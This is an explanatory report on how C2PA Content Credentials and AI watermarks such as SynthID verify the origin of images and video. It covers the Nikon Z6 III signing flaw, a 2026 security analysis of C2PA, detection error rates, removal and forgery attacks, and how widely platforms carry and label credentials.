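A validator, the program that checks manifests, takes the newest manifest in the file, tests the signature, checks whether the certificate chain leads to an authority on its list, reads the timestamp and any revocation information, and recomputes the hashes. Docs.rs' *ValidationState* lists three possible results from the c2pa software library. "Invalid" means a check failed, "Valid" means the record is intact, and "Trusted" means the record is intact and the signer's certificate leads to an authority on the list.

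At the newspaper, a picture editor crops the photograph in an application that supports Content Credentials. The application leaves the camera's manifest in the file and adds a new one, which it signs with its own key. The new manifest records that the application opened an existing picture and cropped it, names the original as the parent, and includes hashes of the original's manifest and the cropped picture.

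Readers never receive the uncropped picture, so their validators cannot check it against the camera's hash. According to C2PA's explainer, the editing application must make that check when it opens the original and record the result in the new manifest. Readers who want to know whether the picture left the camera unaltered therefore depend on the editing application as well as the camera.

When the newspaper publishes the cropped picture without further changes, its software can add an update manifest, a smaller record that notes the publication without a new picture hash. If the website resizes the picture, the software has to make a full new manifest.

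Showing the newspaper's name is harder, because C2PA's trust list covers hardware and software, not news organisations. If the newspaper signs with its own certificate, a validator that relies only on C2PA's list will report "Valid" and not "Trusted". C2PA's implementation guidance suggests adding a separately signed statement of identity, but says that authorities to vet news organisations do not yet exist.

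The table shows what happens to the photograph if C2PA's list includes the makers of the camera and the editing application, and if the validator performs every check.

| What happens | What the file holds | What a validator reports |
|---|---|---|
| The camera saves the picture | The camera's manifest | Trusted: created by this camera |
| The editor crops it in a supporting application | The camera's and the application's manifests | Trusted: opened and cropped, and the original matched when opened |
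| The newspaper signs with its own certificate | Three manifests | Trusted if the validator's lists cover the newspaper's certificate, otherwise Valid |
| Someone retouches it in a program that ignores credentials | The same manifests with different pixels | Invalid: the picture does not match its hash |
| A reader takes a screenshot | No manifest | No Content Credentials found |

The technology site Android Authority tested the fourth case on a Google Pixel 10 phone by putting a false credential on an AI-edited photo of a dog. Google Photos flagged the media information as "missing, modified, or unrecognized", and a second tool reported tampering.

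### What a valid credential proves, and what a missing one does not

A valid credential shows that the holder of a key signed a set of statements and the hashed parts of a file, and that neither has changed since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true, so C2PA's guidance advises reading each one as "Signer asserts that…", and notes that for the time and location there is "only the Signer's good word". If the camera's clock is wrong, the manifest records the wrong time. A camera will also truthfully record that it took a photograph when the scene was staged, or when it was pointed at a screen showing an AI-generated flood. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that a valid credential can even claim human authorship for an image whose hidden watermark identifies it as AI-made.

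C2PA's wording is easy to read as a stronger claim. Its explainer defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as untampered, and describes a badge telling users that a file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". Someone who sees that badge on the flood picture could reasonably conclude that the flood happened.

A missing credential proves nothing on its own. Attaching one is optional, many platforms strip them out, and a forger can delete one in seconds, so Jia and colleagues treat the origin of such a file as unresolved. How strongly a missing credential suggests a fake depends on how common credentials are. Suppose 1% of genuine photographs carry credentials and no fakes do. A missing credential then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If 90% of genuine photographs carried them, it would multiply the odds by ten. Even today, a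 missing credential would be informative if the picture supposedly came from a newspaper known to sign everything it publishes.

C2PA's advice on whether to distrust media without credentials is unsettled. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" and says it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system. In its July 2026 deployment guidance, it tells readers to treat content with missing credentials cautiously.

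Google (2025) prefers to separate media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without such proof. It argues that labelling only AI content leads people to assume that everything unlabelled is real, which researchers call the implied truth effect. But the second group would include nearly everything shot on older cameras, as well as forgeries. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) warn that the absence of C2PA data can itself lower trust in a file.

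### The camera that signed an AI image

In September 2025 a photographer named Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign a picture it had not taken. The camera had a multiple-exposure mode that combined a new shot with a raw photo already on the memory card. Horshack owned two of these cameras and enabled credentials on only one. He photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with the other, then moved the memory card to the signing camera and used the picture as the first exposure. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported on 4 September that the camera had signed the result. Nikon suspended its authenticity service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

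Horshack then showed that the picture didn't have to come from a camera. He generated an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format and grafted the data onto a file from his second camera. The signing camera accepted the file, and the AI-generated picture then passed validation, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

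The camera's own software let Horshack feed in a picture from elsewhere, and the camera signed it as it would have signed a photograph, so he didn't need to steal a key or break any cryptography. Nikon told users that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Revocation can't single out a forged picture, so it also casts doubt on genuine photographs signed under the same certificates. Some checking sites continued to accept the falsified images, according to heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*.

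### The 2026 security analysis

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues present what they call the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one author works for the NSA, which co-wrote the 2025 guidance on Content Credentials. Neal Krawetz, who runs the forensics company Hacker Factor, has a competing interest because he promotes his own scheme for signing media, the Secure Evidence Attribution Label (SEAL). This is a reason to check the findings, and readers can check several of them against C2PA's specification.

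The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products. They ran sample files through public validators and tested a Pixel 10. They also used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that takes what one party to a protocol has seen and works out every kind of event that could have led to it. For example, if a validator has accepted a manifest, the program can show whether the signer must have seen the same timestamp.

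The team judged C2PA against five goals and concluded that it met none of them. Two come from the specification, which claims that validators can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The team added three that they consider essential. Signer and validator should agree on the timestamp, validators using the same specification version and trust lists should agree with each other, and validators should detect a change to any part of the file.

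That verdict is harsher than the one the team gave two months earlier. The announcement of a talk in February, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), says that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making assertions tamper-evident, but that this is not enough. The April paper counts that goal as failed because validators may accept signatures made with a stolen key. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different attackers, since someone without the key still can't alter a signed record unnoticed, but someone with a stolen key can sign a new one.

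**Revocation.** Under version 2.2, a validator may check online whether the signer's certificate has been revoked. C2PA made this query optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. A validator that skips it must return a note saying so, but the note does not count as a failure. The specification also forbids signing software from using revocation lists, which contain every certificate an authority has revoked, because they can be large. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists protect privacy better, since downloading a whole list doesn't show which certificate prompted the download.

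To check whether a signing certificate has been revoked, C2PA relies mainly on a dated status response that honest signing software attaches when it signs. Someone signing with a stolen key has no reason to attach one, and an offline validator can't tell whether the response is missing because the key was stolen or because the camera had no signal.

The team's example is Horshack's AI image. They write that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025 and that "over six months later" Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid, and neither tool mentioned the revocation. The interval doesn't match the paper's date of 23 April 2026, which is between about five months and just under six after the revocation. They may have counted from September, when Nikon suspended the service, or repeated the test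 later, since they revised the long version of the paper on 2 June.

A stricter validator might also have accepted the image. Under version 2.2, revocation does not affect a signature with a trusted timestamp from before the revocation. This makes sense for a stolen key, because everything signed before the theft is still genuine, but not for a camera that was unreliable from the start. Horshack's camera signed its false records in September, before the revocation. If the file carried a trusted timestamp from then, and the authority dated the revocation to November, a validator following the rules would accept the signature.

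**Timestamps.** The formal analysis found that signer and validator always agree on the assertions but may disagree on the timestamp. The signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so anyone with the file can replace it. The team did this to an image, and validators displayed the altered date without noting that it might not be the original.

The specification limits what an attacker can do by replacing a time-stamp. The replacement must come from a time-stamp authority that the validator accepts, and an honest authority certifies only the current time. An attacker can therefore make a picture look newer than it is, but not older. That could still help someone pass off a photo of last year's flood as this morning's, provided the camera's certificate hasn't expired. Backdating would take a dishonest authority or a stolen time-stamping key, and version 2.2 does not require validators to check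 whether a time-stamp authority's certificate has been revoked.

**Bytes outside the hash.** The hash has to exclude the manifest itself, but version 2.2 also lets signing software exclude ordinary metadata, such as a photograph's location. This protects privacy by letting a photographer remove the location later without breaking the signature. The Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location. When the researchers changed it in a Pixel photograph, ProofMode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location without detecting the change. C2PA's explainer states that the hash would expose "any alteration to either the asset or the provenance, however insignificant", which is true of this photograph's pixels but not its location.

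The same file can pass in one validator and fail in another, and two validators can disagree on whether an image is AI-generated. The specification leaves room for this. A validator needs to support only one version of the specification, and manifests do not record which version they follow. If a validator doesn't support an older feature, it may either ignore that feature or treat the whole manifest as being of unknown provenance. Validators may also trust authorities that aren't on C2PA's trust list, so the same file can correctly be "Trusted" in one tool and "Valid" in another.

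**Expiry.** An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA's specification says that a manifest with a trusted timestamp can be checked indefinitely. A manifest without a usable timestamp fails as soon as the signer's certificate expires, which is probably what happened in Arizona. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

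**Certification.** The sharpest disagreement is over C2PA's conformance programme, which opened on 4 June 2025 and covers certificate authorities, validators, and products that attach credentials. C2PA's deployment guidance says applicants must meet published security requirements and demonstrate correctness before C2PA lists them, and it presents a listing as an independent signal that the product works properly. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

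Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relied largely on what companies reported about their own products. They say that nobody examined the products' behaviour or source code, and that the programme set no security requirements for validators. They studied an early version of the rules, which C2PA may have tightened since. Still, the two validators that disagreed about the Nikon image were both conforming products.

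The Pixel 10 shows a different limit of certification. C2PA lists it at the programme's highest level of assurance, and the researchers agreed that it complied with the specification. Google says it strongly protects its keys. Before issuing a certificate, its authorities check that the phone is genuine and started up securely, and how recently its owner installed security updates. The researchers could still change the location because the specification allowed the phone to leave it unprotected.

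### C2PA's position and the fixes so far

C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study, but it had already addressed part of the criticism by stating in its explainer that credentials are not a cure-all for misinformation. It also never claimed to meet three of the researchers' five goals, so the finding that it fails them is a criticism of the design rather than evidence of a broken promise. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that C2PA was not built to establish authenticity, but they argue that some promotional material, including an Adobe video, has overstated what C2PA delivers.

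C2PA already recommends much of what would help. In its implementation guidance, it strongly advises attaching a timestamp and a dated certificate check to every signature, and tells companies to keep keys in secure hardware and revoke them when they suspect a leak. A newspaper that followed this advice would largely avoid the expiry problem. But the newspaper could not stop someone from replacing its timestamps, or make other companies' validators check for revocation.

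The researchers therefore want C2PA to require safeguards including revocation checks that protect privacy, timestamps that nobody can swap unnoticed, hashes that cover the whole file, and independent security audits of certified products. When a photographer needs to remove a location, the researchers suggest using additional signatures instead of leaving the location unprotected.

Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted several of their suggestions. C2PA's own announcement of that version highlights support for live video and additional file types. The researchers say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns, and C2PA's guidance still listed it as the current version in July. They advise against relying on Content Credentials for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures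 and legal evidence until C2PA or the makers of validators fix the remaining problems.

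## How do watermarks work, and where do they fail?

A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself. People should not notice it, but a matching detector can find it. Copies of the content usually carry the watermark too, whereas a screenshot loses a Content Credential because that record sits in the file, next to the picture. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes an AI watermark as the functional opposite of a digital signature, because the watermark should survive alterations that would break a signature.

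The main system in use is SynthID, which Google DeepMind built and other AI developers, including OpenAI, have adopted. Google's count of marked images and videos passed 180 billion in October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

### Hiding the signal and finding it

SynthID marks an image after the generator has finished it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that Google trains together. The encoder *f* makes small changes to the pixels of an image *x* to produce an almost identical image *f*(*x*). The decoder *g* gives any image a score, which should be high only if the mark is there.

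In each round of training, the software marks an image and then alters it at random, for example by cropping, compressing or darkening it. The decoder has to tell altered marked images from altered unmarked ones, and the software adjusts both the marking network and the decoder to reduce mistakes. The visible difference between the original image *x* and the marked version *f*(*x*) must stay within a limit, *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε. Raising ε would help the mark survive alterations but would eventually make it visible.

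The encoder can also write a short message, called the payload, which might identify the company or model that made the image. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Longer messages are harder to keep both invisible and readable. Plain images are also hard to mark, because a logo or a flat grey sky has little detail to hide changes in. Gowal and colleagues note that a developer can choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked.

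Other schemes add the mark during generation. A diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, turns random noise into a picture step by step. The developer can arrange the starting noise in a secret pattern, and the detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise. The finished picture needs no changes, but the mark works with only one type of model and checking can be slow. Google wanted one detector for all its models, and expects people to check images far more often than they make them.

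SynthID marks the pixels in video and the frequencies in audio. Text is harder to mark because readers see every word, which leaves less room to hide anything. Susser and colleagues point out that computer code usually takes a weaker mark than a story does.

### False alarms and misses

A simple detector reads a string of bits from the image and counts how many match the expected mark. Suppose the mark has 48 bits and the detector reports a match when 40 or more agree. If the image is unmarked, each bit it reads is like a coin toss, with an even chance of agreeing. The probability of a false alarm is therefore the number of 48-bit strings with at least 40 matches, divided by the number of all such strings:

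P = [C(48,40) + C(48,41) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ = 465,174,935 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 1.65 × 10⁻⁶

That is about 1.7 in a million, or 165 false alarms in 100 million unmarked images. Now suppose that compression has damaged a marked image, so that the detector misreads each bit with a probability of 10%. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Matching bits required | False alarms per 100 million unmarked images | Damaged marked images missed |
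|---|---|---|
| 36 of 48 | About 36,000 | 0.07% |
| 40 of 48 | 165 | 4.6% |
| 44 of 48 | 0.08 | 53% |

A longer mark makes it easier to choose a threshold. With 256 bits, a detector could require at least 192 matches, which would tolerate errors in a quarter of the bits, and random bits would pass less than once in 10¹⁵ tries.

Real detectors have higher false-alarm rates than this arithmetic suggests, because the bits they read from unmarked images do not behave like independent coin tosses. In an extreme case, if the 48 bits came in 24 pairs that always agreed, the false-alarm rate at the 40-bit threshold would rise from 1.7 in a million to about 1 in 1,300. The arithmetic also assumes that the detector checks for one particular 48-bit mark. If it accepted any of 1,000 customers' marks, the rate would be up to 1,000 times higher.

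Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold by experiment. The developer runs the decoder on *n* images known to be unmarked and records their scores. To test a new image, the developer counts how many of those scores are at least as high as the new one, adds one, and divides by *n* + 1. If 4 out of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high, the result is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, so a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm limit would report a mark. The method needs no assumption about coins, but a limit of one in a million requires about a million unmarked images, and they have to resemble the ones people will check.

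The share of accusations that are false also depends on how common marked images are. With a detector that finds 99.7% of marks and has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 91% of detections will be correct if 1 in 100 of the images checked is marked. If 1 in 1,000 is marked, only about half will be correct.

### Compression, cropping and screenshots

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs, applying 30 everyday changes such as crops, rotations, filters, noise, overlaid text and compression. They set the detector's threshold to give a 0.1% false-alarm rate on the harshest versions of these changes. The detector found 99.98% of marks when the strength of each change varied at random, 99.72% when each change was at its most severe, and 98.06% under the most severe combinations of changes. The best rival system found 90.62% at random strength and 83.37% at full strength.

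These are Google's own figures for the partner version. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the public detector's documents give no accuracy rates.

Nemecek and colleagues got a similar result with a different system, Pixel Seal, a watermark published by Meta. They put a 256-bit mark on 500 AI-generated images and made three altered copies of each: one compressed, one cropped by 10% and enlarged again, and one shrunk, compressed and enlarged to imitate a screenshot. They counted a mark as detected if at least 75% of its bits matched. The worst image still matched on 90%, while unmarked images averaged 50%. But each copy had undergone only one of these treatments, and a clip that has passed through several accounts may have undergone all of them more than once.

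Watermarks survive less often when someone feeds the image to another AI model. In results that Jia and colleagues collected, one watermark survived AI regeneration of the image in 99.8% of cases, but only 36.3% of marks were still detectable after a model turned the image into a video. People now commonly animate photographs, so a mark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

### Deliberate removal

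A watermark that survives everyday edits may still not withstand someone trying to remove it. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, and that Google aims to make attacks difficult and expensive. In *MarkNull* (2026), researchers tried nine removal methods on 20 images made by Google's Imagen 3 and checked the results through Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Eight methods defeated the detector on every image, and the ninth failed on all of them.

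Twenty images is a small sample, but a method with a true success rate below about 86% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding on all 20. The test shows that a determined person can remove the mark from a picture they care about, but it doesn't measure how many people try.

*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that current removal tools consistently leave traces that a separate detector can pick up, even when the watermark is gone. Erasing the watermark therefore does not guarantee that an AI image will pass as an untouched photograph. The traces are weaker evidence than the watermark, though, because they don't identify the generator that made the image.

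### Forgery

The opposite attack puts an AI watermark on something that AI did not make. Somebody who wanted residents to ignore the flood could watermark a genuine photograph of the flooded high street, then invite everyone to check it and conclude that AI made it.

Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, showed that some watermarks for generators that build an image piece by piece can be forged. They altered authentic images to imitate a generator's mark. They imagined a photographer doing this so that AI companies, which try to avoid training on synthetic images, would not train on the photographs. Whether removal or forgery worked better depended on the scheme, and neither required access to the model's internals.

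*Reject and Report* (2026) measures how often a detector accepts forgeries of a research watermark hidden in a diffusion model's starting noise. Without a defence, the detector accepted between 75% and 99% of forgeries, depending on the type of forgery and the model. With one defence, it accepted between 1% and 17% of forgeries and still accepted every genuine mark. With another, it accepted between 82% and 100% of forgeries. SynthID works differently from all these schemes, so these rates don't apply to it.

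Google has two partial defences against forged marks. It trains SynthID to make each mark depend on the image, which should stop anyone from copying a mark from one image to another. A developer can also store a fingerprint of each image its service generates, a compact numerical description that similar images share. A flood photograph with a forged mark would then match nothing in the records. Storing fingerprints costs money, and false matches become more common as the collection grows, so Gowal and colleagues expect developers to delete them after a time. Only the developer can check the records, so the person whose photograph is in dispute has to ask it to do so.

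A "detected" result can mislead even when nobody has forged the watermark. According to the public detector's FAQ, it means that a participating AI model probably generated or edited the file, so a real photograph edited with an AI tool may carry the same mark as an AI-generated one.

### Who can run the detector

In May 2025 Google offered its SynthID Detector to journalists, media professionals and researchers who joined a waiting list (*SynthID Detector*). It opened the tool to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as partners whose media the detector can recognise, with Apple to follow. Users can also ask Gemini to check media, and OpenAI has released its own verification tool.

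*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recounts how the detector helped to debunk a hoax photograph of a senator in hospital. This worked because the hoaxer had used a participating generator and left the mark in place. A "not detected" result from the site could mean that the file came from another generator or that heavy editing removed its mark.

Google keeps the detector's code private, limits how many files each person can check in a day, and bans automated bulk checking. With a copy of the detector, or unlimited use of it, an attacker could keep testing altered files until one produced the desired result. Signatures avoid this problem because checking one takes only the public key. Watermarks have no equally robust equivalent yet. Gowal and colleagues list public detection based on cryptographic signatures as future work, and say it will probably need larger payloads.

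Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot measure how often the detector is wrong. To be reasonably confident that false alarms occur less than once in 100,000 files, a researcher would have to check about 300,000 unmarked files without a false alarm, which the site's terms prohibit. If the detector flags a photographer's genuine picture, they therefore have no independent error rate to cite in their defence and must rely on Google to investigate. Opening the detector to the public gives attackers more chances to practise. The EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, notes in a guide for journalists that people have already made tools that they claim remove SynthID.

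### Models that people run themselves

An AI developer that runs its model as an online service can mark every output, because the user has no access to the marking software. The developer loses this control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. If marking is a separate step after generation, whoever runs the model can skip it. Nemecek and colleagues, for example, switched off the watermarker built into Stable Diffusion XL so that it would not interfere with the mark they were testing.

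A developer can make a watermark harder to remove by training it into the model's weights, but someone who has the weights may be able to remove it by training them further. Gowal and colleagues regard removal as particularly easy if the developer also publishes the watermarking system. Many hosted services also lack adequate watermarking. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 38% of AI image generators had it.

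A forger can avoid having to remove a watermark by using a generator that never adds one, so watermarks are better at catching careless or honest users than determined deceivers.

Susser and colleagues conclude that watermarks are more useful for measuring how much synthetic material is in circulation than for judging single files, much as health officials test wastewater to follow a disease through a town. The errors matter less in bulk because an analyst can correct for them:

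share marked = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a platform's detector flags 5.1% of a million uploads, then at the 0.1% false-positive and 99.7% detection rates used above, about 5.0% carry the mark. This is a minimum for the share of AI content, because it leaves out generators that don't take part in the watermarking scheme. Making the estimate also requires permission to run the detector in bulk.

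### When the watermark contradicts the credential

A picture can carry both a Content Credential and a watermark, but checking tools usually read only one of them. In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated the risk by signing each of their 500 watermarked AI images twice with the same key. One manifest recorded that an AI model had created the image. The other recorded only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor" and left out the field that would have disclosed the AI origin. The team says C2PA's specification allows that omission.

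They then uploaded an example to the public Content Credentials Verify site. The site described the image as AI-generated when it carried the first manifest and as human-edited when it carried the second, although the pixels were identical. The only warning was about the team's self-issued certificate, and it would not have appeared if the signer had used a recognised one. The watermark was intact in both versions, but the site did not check for it.

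The researchers call the misleading version an "authenticated fake", and propose that checking tools read both signals and compare them:

| Valid credential? | AI watermark found? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence from either |
| No | Yes | Evidence of AI origin, with no history |
| Yes | No | The credential stands alone |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The two agree |
| Yes, but it does not mention AI | Yes | Contradiction |

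They tried this on 3,500 images, 2,000 of them contradictory, including copies that they had compressed, cropped or put through the imitation screenshot. The check sorted every image correctly, which is unsurprising because the watermark survived every alteration in the test and the rules are mechanical once it has been read. If someone removes the watermark first, the image moves to the third row, where there is no watermark to contradict a misleading credential. Nemecek and colleagues consider this arguably more dangerous than the contradiction.

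The label "authenticated fake" also assumes that the watermark is correct. A genuine photograph with a valid camera credential and a forged watermark would get the same label. A newsroom can learn from the comparison that one of the two signals is misleading, but a person must find out which.

Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA could require signing software to check for a watermark before issuing a credential, which would catch the problem earlier. Editing programs would then need access to a detector for every watermarking scheme in use, and developers prefer to restrict that access.

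### Recovering a stripped credential

The two methods can also support each other. Before publishing the flood photograph, the newspaper could store its manifest in an online database and hide the record's number in the picture as a watermark. If a platform strips the manifest, a checking tool can read the number from the pixels, look it up and show the original record. C2PA calls this kind of link a soft binding, and it calls the exact hash inside the manifest a hard binding.

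A record recovered through a watermark is weaker evidence than one attached to the file. Once the platform has recompressed the picture, its bytes no longer match the hash in the manifest, so only the watermark links the picture to the manifest. A forger who could copy the newspaper's mark onto a different image would attach the newspaper's history to that image. A sensible checking tool would show the stored thumbnail next to the picture so the reader can compare them.

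Recovery also needs a more exact reading than detection. A detector can tolerate eight wrong bits out of 48 because it compares them with a known mark, but one wrong digit in a record number leads to the wrong record or to none. In Google's tests of SynthID-O, the decoder read 99.59% of bits correctly after everyday changes of random strength. If the errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly only about 57% of the time.

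Repeating the message helps correct such errors. A 45-bit number can identify 35 trillion records, and it fits into the payload three times. If the checking tool takes a majority vote on each bit, the chance of reading the whole number correctly rises to about 99.8%. Under the harshest combinations of changes, bit accuracy fell to 89.46%, and at that accuracy the same scheme would recover the number only about a quarter of the time.

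## How many images and videos carry Content Credentials, and do viewers see them?

A checking tool can recover a stripped credential only if somebody attached one in the first place, and the recovery helps the public only if somebody sees the result. The reach of Content Credentials therefore depends on four steps. A camera, program or publisher attaches the credential. It survives upload, at least until the platform has read it. The platform displays a label, and the viewer notices and understands the label. Multiplying the four rates gives the share of viewings in which the credential informs anyone:

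reach = P(attached) × P(survives, if attached) × P(displayed, if it survives) × P(noticed and understood, if displayed)

### Who signs

Of the tools that attach Content Credentials, AI generators do so most consistently. *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), published by IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, lists OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft as companies that embed credentials in their AI-generated content. Meta is the main exception, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that Meta did not seem to attach credentials to images and videos made on meta.ai. Meta instead uses an older IPTC tag that names the type of source but carries no signature. In October 2025, OpenAI also left both credentials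 and visible watermarks off videos made with the developer version of Sora, its video generator.

Phones matter more than professional cameras because they take far more pictures, and the three best-known makers take different approaches. Google's Pixel 10 phones sign ordinary photographs (Goldman, 2025, *Big Tech’s standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*). Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds a credential only when someone edits a picture with AI. Apple has built its own system, an opt-in mode on its two newest Pro phones. The sensor signs the picture data at capture, and Apple's servers develop it into a reference copy that nobody can alter (MacRumors, 2026, *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity*). According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), the copy carries Apple's signature and the design is a move away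 from C2PA. Critics quoted in the InfoQ article pointed out that a user could still photograph a screen.

Leica and Nikon sell high-end professional cameras that use older versions of the standard, and Sony has two still cameras and a camcorder that can sign. Canon supports signing on two models and aims the service at news organisations. PhotoWorkout, a photography site, reports that Canon charges a subscription for it and planned to start in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026. Adobe's Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere can all record edits.

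News publishers have been slower. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, signs its daily news programme as a finished video file. The standard now covers live streams, but as of July 2026 IPTC knew of no broadcaster signing them outside a trial. A publisher's identity certificate costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, and IPTC expects most of the expense to come from changing newsroom systems, such as making them sign every resized copy of a picture.

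IPTC also advises publishers to delete all existing credentials just before publication and add one of their own. This protects sources, because editing tools are still bad at removing sensitive details. But if a newspaper follows the advice, its readers will see only the newspaper's signature on the flood photograph, not the camera's, and will have to trust the newspaper's account of everything that happened earlier.

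### What IPTC's crawler found

The best count of credentials on published images comes from IPTC's Metawatch, a program that fetches images from websites and checks each for a manifest. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the run of 1 July 2026 found 15 manifests in 6,845 images, or 0.22%. If the images were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 0.12% and 0.36%. The sample is not quite random, because images on one site tend to pass through the same software and so tend to keep or lose their manifests together.

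The sites with credentials are mostly news sites, in countries including Kyrgyzstan, Chad, Mauritania and Nepal, and IPTC doesn't explain there how it chose them. The crawler checks each image after the publisher's systems have processed it, so it counts a photograph as unsigned if the camera signed it but the web server removed the credential. It also misses credentials that exist only in an online database. The 0.22% therefore measures what a visitor to a news site would find in the file, and is a poor guide to pictures on phones or in social media feeds.

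Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own website, where IPTC signs every picture in its blog posts. Without those the rate is about 0.16%. The signers are more revealing than the total:

| Signer | Images |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 |
| IPTC | 4 |
| Adobe | 3 |
| Canva, a design program | 2 |

No camera maker or news organisation appears among the signers. The three images signed by Adobe could be edited photographs, graphics or AI pictures. On this evidence, a credential on a news site is more likely to disclose an AI image than to authenticate a photograph, though 15 images is a small sample. Thirteen of them passed validation. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one had changed after signing, which IPTC says usually happens when a content delivery network recompresses a picture.

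Metawatch found 4 manifests on 19 May, 5 on 3 June, and 15 on both 15 June and 1 July. The increase may not reflect wider adoption, because the sample also grew, from roughly 4,400 images to 6,845, and adding a few sites that sign their images would have been enough to produce it.

At this rate, a missing credential multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by only about 1.002.

### What happens at upload

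In October 2025 reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried a credential naming OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, adding "Altered or synthetic content" to the video's description, which people see only if they open it.

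That test used one clip from one generator, so it can't give a success rate, but eight removals out of eight leave little doubt that removing credentials was the usual practice at the time. LinkedIn was still removing them in July 2026. It shows a small "cr" pin on images with valid credentials, and a user who clicks the pin can see which tool signed the file and who owns the certificate. But LinkedIn strips the credential from the copy it displays, so anyone who downloads the picture and loads it into a checking tool will find no credential.

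A platform can therefore read a credential when a file is uploaded, label the file and discard the credential. The label is enough for viewers who trust the platform, but a journalist who wants to check the claim needs the credential itself, as does the next platform if somebody reposts the clip.

Users remove credentials too, often without knowing. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata that many platforms rely on, as did cropping it. IPTC defends removable credentials, arguing that many tools have legitimate reasons to remove metadata and that a credential nobody could delete might cause compatibility problems and take control away from users.

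### Which platforms show a label

In the first of two audits of AI labels, published in October 2025, Indicator put up 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

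For the March 2026 audit Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* worked out from the results which signals each platform appeared to read:

| Platform | What it appeared to read | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
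| LinkedIn | C2PA credentials, but not IPTC's tag | 67% |
| Pinterest | Both, but only OpenAI's simpler form of credential | 67% |
| YouTube | Credentials from OpenAI, but not Meta's tag | About 50% |
| TikTok | Not Meta's tag | About a third |
| Instagram | IPTC's tag, but not C2PA credentials | 15 of 105 |

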